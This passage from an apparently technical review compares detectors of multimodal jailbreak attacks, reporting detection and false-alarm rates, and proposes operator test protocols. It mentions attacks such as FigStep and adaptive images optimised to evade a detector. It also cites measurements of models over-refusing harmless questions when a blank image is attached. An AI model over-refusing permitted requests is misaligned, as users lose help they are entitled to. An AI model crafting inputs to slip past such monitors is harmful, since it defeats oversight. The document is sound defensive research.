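$$\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(m,x),\ \text{“Sorry”}\big).$$

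The first term, with $\lambda = 0.1$, keeps the mask small, and the second rewards masks that make the model open its reply with "Sorry". The mask selects fewer than 2% of neurons. Switching these off at a single layer raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.2 in Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 in LLaVA. Switching off five times as many random neurons had almost no effect.

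JDJN, trained on JailBreakV and MM-Vet, detected 99.7% of JailBreakV attacks, all FigStep attacks and 94.2% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA-1.5, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. JailBreakV contains FigStep examples, so JAMLLM is the fairer test of detection on an unfamiliar attack.

JDJN's results depend heavily on its training data. Trained on FigStep alone, it caught all FigStep attacks but only 73.2% of JailBreakV and 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks. HiddenDetect caught fewer of the JailBreakV and JAMLLM attacks (33.5% and 34.0%), while GradSafe, which uses four examples, caught more (86.2% and 53.4%).

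Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector, JDJN, with pictures optimised both to produce a harmful answer and to keep the selected neurons close to their original values. The detector still caught 90.3% of these attacks.

**LoD**, the detector by Liang and colleagues, is trained without jailbreaks. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmless requests from plainly harmful ones and outputs the probability that a request is unsafe. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifiers do this well, so each request gets a short list of probabilities. An autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress and rebuild these lists for harmless requests. LoD flags a request if the rebuilt list differs too much from the original.

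For example, if harmless requests usually have probabilities of harm near 0.05 at three layers, the network learns to reconstruct values like those. Given an attack with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, it might output 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07. The squared differences add up to about 0.47, compared with perhaps 0.001 for a harmless request. Attacks lower the probabilities of harm, but the detector can still catch them because the probabilities stay above those of harmless requests.

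LoD's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on all five attacks and all three models. Because these scores are nearly perfect, LoD should be tested on harder harmless inputs. Its harmful training prompts come from AdvBench and its harmless ones from GQA, a set of questions about images, so the classifiers could partly learn to tell commands from questions. The autoencoder learns only from harmless inputs, so it could also mistake unfamiliar harmless requests for attacks. JailDAM also relies on reconstructing harmless inputs, and its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when Hua and colleagues added kinds of harmless data it had not seen.

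SALLIE, by Azov and colleagues, stores the hidden states of labelled examples at many layers. For a new request, it computes the share of attacks among the nearest stored examples at each layer, then averages these shares over a range of layers. If attacks make up 4, 5 and 3 of the five nearest examples at three layers, the score is 0.8, which exceeds the threshold of 0.65 for text in Phi-3.5.

With settings tuned for each model, SALLIE's F1 was 0.87 on Phi-3.5 and 0.84 on Gemma-3 but only 0.52 on SmolVLM2, where it missed every FigStep attack. On Gemma-3, it missed all 140 prompt injections from one source but caught 99% of those from another. GPT-4.1 Mini, which judged each request directly without using hidden states, had the highest F1 in the test, 0.93.

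### Choosing between them

HiddenDetect best suits an operator with a new open-weight model, few labelled examples and mostly typed requests. It can log or prioritise requests for review while the operator collects data, and a person can inspect the words behind its scores. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard against requests hidden in pictures, especially if the operator needs a low false positive rate.

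LoD is the natural next step for an operator who has a few hundred labelled harmless and harmful requests but no jailbreaks. An operator who also has known attacks can use contrastive scoring or JDJN, which did much better than HiddenDetect in their developers' tests. The attack examples should cover several methods, since JDJN lost nearly half its ability to catch JAMLLM when trained on FigStep alone. As the multi-turn result shows, detecting a new kind of attack requires adding a few examples of it to the next round of training.

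JDJN also requires gradients and examples of successful attacks on the model. These examples are hard to collect when attacks rarely succeed, and a detector also has less to add in that case. SALLIE suits a company that already has tens of thousands of labelled requests and wants to detect prompt injections as well. If an extra model call for every request is acceptable, a strong general model is a sensible baseline for all of these methods.

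A trained detector may not need refitting from scratch when the model changes. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model on a screenshot task and repeated their search for neurons. At the layers they checked, 81% to 94% of the neurons they found were also in the original model's set. After safety training on FigStep, the number of such neurons roughly halved. They didn't test whether the original classifier still worked on either version, so an operator should rerun known attacks before reusing any trained detector on a changed model.

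## False alarms on harmless images and prompts

Almost all requests to a real service are harmless, so a detector's false alarms can affect far more people than its correct detections. In Hua and colleagues' mixed benchmark, HiddenDetect flagged between 17% and 57% of harmless inputs, depending on the model.

### Why a harmless request can score high

The band score rises with the average logit of the 20 refusal tokens, ten of which name a harm or warn of one. If a harmless question about a poisonous mushroom raises the logits of those ten tokens by 6 and leaves the others, such as "sorry", unchanged, the average rises by 3. A jailbreak that raises all 20 logits by 3 increases the average by the same amount, so the two requests get the same score if their logit vectors have the same norm.

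Pictures of alarming but legitimate subjects can also cause false alarms. A kitchen knife, a medical scan and a news photograph of an explosion could all raise the scores of words such as "dangerous" and "warning". Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues report scores for such pictures separately. Refusal rates give some indication, because a model about to refuse a harmless question should often have a high refusal score. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports refusal rates for ten models. With no picture, they refused fewer than 7% of harmless questions. When harmless questions came with a harmful picture, nine of the models refused fewer than 26%, but Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42%.

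Text inside the picture had a stronger effect. When the picture showed harmful words, the ten models refused between 10% and 60% of the harmless questions. The paper attributes this to the models reading the words and responding to them as they would to typed text.

What the text in an image says seems to affect refusals more than the presence of text does. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 VLMs pictures of printed instructions, some harmful and some harmless, and asked for a description of each. Seventeen of the models refused fewer than 2% of the pictures with harmless instructions, and the other refused 13%. For harmful instructions, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 70%. A detector that reacts in the same way would not flag most shopping lists and road signs, but it might flag a poster warning about fraud or a screenshot of a threat that the recipient wants to report.

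Some models refuse more often when any image is attached. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent several models harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, with and without the same blank white image. Adding the image raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The refusal rate for neutral questions hardly changed in most of the hosted models.

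The blank image had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B, two of the models Hua and colleagues tested with HiddenDetect. But it raised refusals by 28 to 32 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, another open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues measured only replies, so the effect on refusal scores is an inference. If the scores rise with refusals, an operator who moves from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL could see many more false alarms on harmless questions with pictures, even after setting a new threshold on text.

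A harmless request can also exceed the threshold because it differs from the requests used to set it. Suppose the calibration set contains only tame questions, whose band scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.12 then gives an FPR of 1%. If a hospital's questions about drugs and injuries average 0.10 with the same standard deviation, about 25% of them exceed the threshold.

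### Measured false positive rates

Hua and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 harmless inputs. The 450 VizWiz questions come with images, while the XSTest and FigTxt inputs are text only. The table gives false-alarm rates for HiddenDetect and, on LLaVA-1.6, for three other detectors. The last detector is the nearest-neighbour version of Hua and colleagues' contrastive scoring at layer 16, with rates averaged over 20 training runs.

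| Detector | Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| HiddenDetect | InternVL3 | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| GradSafe | LLaVA-1.6 | 96.9% | 64.9% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.6 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| Contrastive scoring | LLaVA-1.6 | 94.1% | 10.1% |

These rates are more useful than the accuracy figures printed beside them. For HiddenDetect on Qwen2.5-VL, the printed accuracy is 76.5%, but a TPR of 85.4% and an FPR of 37.3% give 74.1% on a balanced set. For InternVL3, the printed accuracy is 62.5%, but the rates give 55.8%. The InternVL3 row is therefore less reliable than the LLaVA row, where the figures agree.

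Hua and colleagues don't explain how they set HiddenDetect's threshold. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed more attacks. GradSafe's high FPR on LLaVA is probably also due to its threshold, because they used the original fixed value of 0.25, which nobody had tuned for LLaVA.

They also don't give the FPR for each harmless set, so an operator of a photo service can't tell what rate to expect on images. On LLaVA, an FPR of 16.8% means 168 false alarms among 1,000 harmless inputs. If all of them came from the 450 photographs, the FPR on images would be 37%. If none did, the FPR would be zero on images and 31% on text.

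JailGuard detects attacks by checking whether a model's answers to altered copies of a request disagree, which can cause false alarms on harmless photographs. When a VizWiz user asked the model to read a blurry CAPTCHA, it read different characters in each altered copy, and JailGuard flagged the request as an attack.

### When attacks are rare

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all requests, then

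$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. At the rates measured on LLaVA, HiddenDetect would catch 799 of the attacks and also flag 16,632 (16.8%) of the 99,000 harmless requests. Only 4.6% of the 17,431 flagged requests would be real attacks. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the same rates would make that share 83%.

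| Detector and model | Real attacks per 100 flags, half of requests are attacks | Real attacks per 100 flags, 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 | 83 | 4.6 |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 2.3 |
| HiddenDetect, InternVL3 | 55 | 1.2 |
| Contrastive scoring, LLaVA-1.6 | 90 | 8.6 |

Even the trained detector would raise more than nine false alarms in every ten if 1% of requests were attacks. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their test, which they balanced between attacks and harmless requests for statistical reasons.

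A stricter threshold improves precision but misses many more attacks. HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA in this test is 0.901. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC implies a TPR of about 80% at an FPR of 16.8%, almost exactly what Hua and colleagues measured. The same assumption gives estimates for other thresholds, supposing 1% of requests are attacks.

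| FPR | Estimated TPR | Real attacks per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 80% | 5 |
| 5% | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 31% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 51 |

If the operator wants half of all flags to be real attacks, the detector will miss about 90% of attacks. The estimates are least certain at the strictest thresholds.

Whether to block flagged requests depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongly blocked user. Zhang and colleagues give a break-even formula for the effect of attaching a picture, and it carries over to a detector. Blocking pays off if one successful attack is worse than one wrongly blocked request by at least the factor

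$$k^\star = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}.$$

When 1% of inputs are attacks, this factor is about 21 for HiddenDetect on LLaVA and 43 on Qwen2.5-VL. A service that could leak instructions for a serious crime might accept that many false alarms, while a photo-captioning tool probably would not. The calculation assumes that every attack would succeed unless blocked. If the model already refuses half of them, the factor doubles.

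### The hard case for text

XSTest is the hardest text set Jiang and colleagues used, because its safe prompts are worded like unsafe ones. A typical example is asking how to kill a stuck computer program. HiddenDetect's AUROC on XSTest is 0.868 for LLaVA and 0.762 for Qwen-VL. Under the same normal assumption, a threshold that catches 80% of the unsafe prompts would flag about 23% of the safe ones on LLaVA, 30% on CogVLM and 43% on Qwen-VL.

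The danger words on the token list are a plausible cause of the false alarms, but the models' tendency to refuse harmless requests probably contributes too. When Zhang and colleagues tested sensitive-sounding harmless questions without images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 38% and InternVL3-8B refused 48%. A detector that measures the leaning towards refusal would make the same mistakes. These rates aren't directly comparable with the FPRs on Hua and colleagues' benchmark, because the questions came from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

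The detector inherits some false alarms from the model, flagging harmless requests that the model would have refused anyway. These do no further harm to the user, so an operator should count them separately from false alarms on requests the model would have answered.

### Trained detectors have the same problem

Gan and colleagues trained three versions of JDJN, their neuron-based classifier, on the same attacks but different harmless data. They then measured each version's false positive rate on five harmless sets with LLaVA-1.5. One of these sets, MM-Bench, contains multiple-choice questions about pictures, and two others contain requests for agents that operate a computer or phone screen.

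| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpots | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Each version of the classifier does perfectly on the kind of harmless input it was trained on. But the version trained on MM-Bench flags 34.6% of ordinary text prompts, and 86.5% on MiniGPT-4. Gan and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned superficial cues, such as whether the request includes an image or limits the answer to A, B, C or D. Training on MM-Vet works better because its open questions resemble what people usually ask a VLM.

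Even with good training data, the MM-Vet version flagged 17% of XSTest's safe prompts and 39% of OR-Bench on LLaVA. Gan and colleagues found that it also sometimes flagged a request to list key events of the Second World War. They regard XSTest and OR-Bench as stress tests, not everyday use, and note that strong commercial models such as GPT-4 have refused more than 90% of OR-Bench. But the four hosted models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused only 10% to 16% of a 100-prompt OR-Bench sample without an image. For models like these, a detector with an FPR of 39% would cause far more wrongful refusals than the model itself.

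JailDAM fails differently because it flags any input it reconstructs badly. Hua and colleagues measured a precision of 0.949 when the harmless inputs were MM-Vet questions similar to its training data. Precision fell to 0.569 when they added text-only instructions and questions about medical images.

Part of that fall occurs because adding harmless inputs to a test lowers precision even if the FPR stays the same. The reconstruction errors are clearer evidence. They averaged 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical images, so JailDAM rated the medical images slightly more suspicious than attacks on average. The text-only instructions had low errors and caused few false alarms.

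Hua and colleagues then gave JailDAM a second network trained on attacks and used the difference between the two networks' errors as the score. On their mixed benchmark, this raised the TPR from 70.6% to 93.4% but lowered the FPR only from 27.1% to 24.4%.

In principle, HiddenDetect has an advantage on unfamiliar images because it doesn't compare requests with a store of harmless examples. An unfamiliar image, such as a medical scan, raises the score only if it moves the layer states toward the refusal words.

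### A test protocol for harmless inputs

The following protocol takes one pass through the model per input, plus a reply where step 6 needs one.

1. **Collect several harmless sets.** Include ordinary photo questions, alarming but legitimate pictures (knives in kitchens, medical scans, news photographs), screenshots, and text with alarming words. About 300 inputs per set are enough to detect an FPR well above 1%. Leave out any inputs used to set up the detector.
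2. **Copy the attack's visual format.** Print harmless requests in the same font and layout as the attacks, and send them with the same typed message. DUAL-Bench has 1,200 harmless printed instructions, each with five altered versions (for example, rotated or in smaller type).
3. **Build matched pairs that differ only in intent.** With the same photograph of a knife, one question might ask how to sharpen it and the other how to smuggle it into a stadium. Count how often the harmful request scores higher, where chance is 50%, and how often the detector flags both.
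4. **Add irrelevant pictures to text prompts.** Run each prompt with no picture, with a small blank picture and with a large one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, black canvases led to 22 points more refusals than white ones in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and large canvases to 16 points more than small ones in Qwen3-VL-8B.
5. **Report the FPR for each set at one fixed threshold.** An average hides the worst case: if three sets have an FPR of 1% and the fourth has 25%, the average is 7%.
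6. **Check the model's own replies.** Record how many of the wrongly flagged requests the model would have answered.
7. **Convert to precision.** Use the service's estimated share of attacks, and repeat the calculation with a share ten times lower.

Step 3 is the hardest to do with existing data. Ren and colleagues made their harmless instructions by replacing the dangerous words in harmful ones, so a question about making a bomb might become one about making a cake. These pairs control well for format, but a detector that only recognises dangerous topics could still tell them apart. The text pairs that Hua and colleagues used to choose layers are better for this step because both prompts in a pair use the same alarming word. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images in 20 categories. ViSU can be used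 to test whether the detector separates safe pictures from unsafe ones, but the operator would have to write the questions about intent.

There are still few benchmarks of over-refusal on images. Ren and colleagues describe MOSSBench, which has 300 harmless questions, as the only earlier one. Its questions are about enough for a single set in step 1, and none of these benchmarks replaces a sample of the service's own requests.

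### Responding to borderline scores

An operator can use two thresholds, blocking only requests that score above the stricter one and sending those that score between the two to a slower, stronger model for a second check.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, the detector would block about 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests at the stricter threshold, which has an FPR of 0.1%. It would send another 700 attacks and 16,500 harmless requests to the stronger second model. If that model performed as GPT-4 did on XSTest in Xie and colleagues' test, catching 97% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging about 11% of safe ones, it would flag about 680 of these attacks and 1,800 of the harmless requests. False alarms would fall from 16.8% of harmless requests to about 1.9%, and the second model would process only 17% of the traffic. The real figures would probably be worse, because the two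 detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same alarming prompts.

Even when both checks flag a request, the model doesn't have to refuse outright. Ren and colleagues propose safe completion, in which the model does the harmless part of the task and warns about the harmful part without repeating it. If asked to describe a picture that contains a dangerous instruction, the model would describe the background and layout and mention that the text asks for something harmful. This still gives users with a legitimate reason some help and, if done correctly, gives attackers nothing usable.

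Current models rarely give safe completions unprompted. The best of the 18, GPT-5-Nano, gave one for 12.9% of the harmful pictures, and the Qwen models averaged 3.9%. An operator would need to add an instruction to flagged requests and test whether it works. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such instructions. The blank image raised refusals by 23 to 54 points on three hosted models, and telling them to disregard it reversed only 6 to 12 points of that rise. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the image alone had no effect, the same instruction raised refusals by 32 points.
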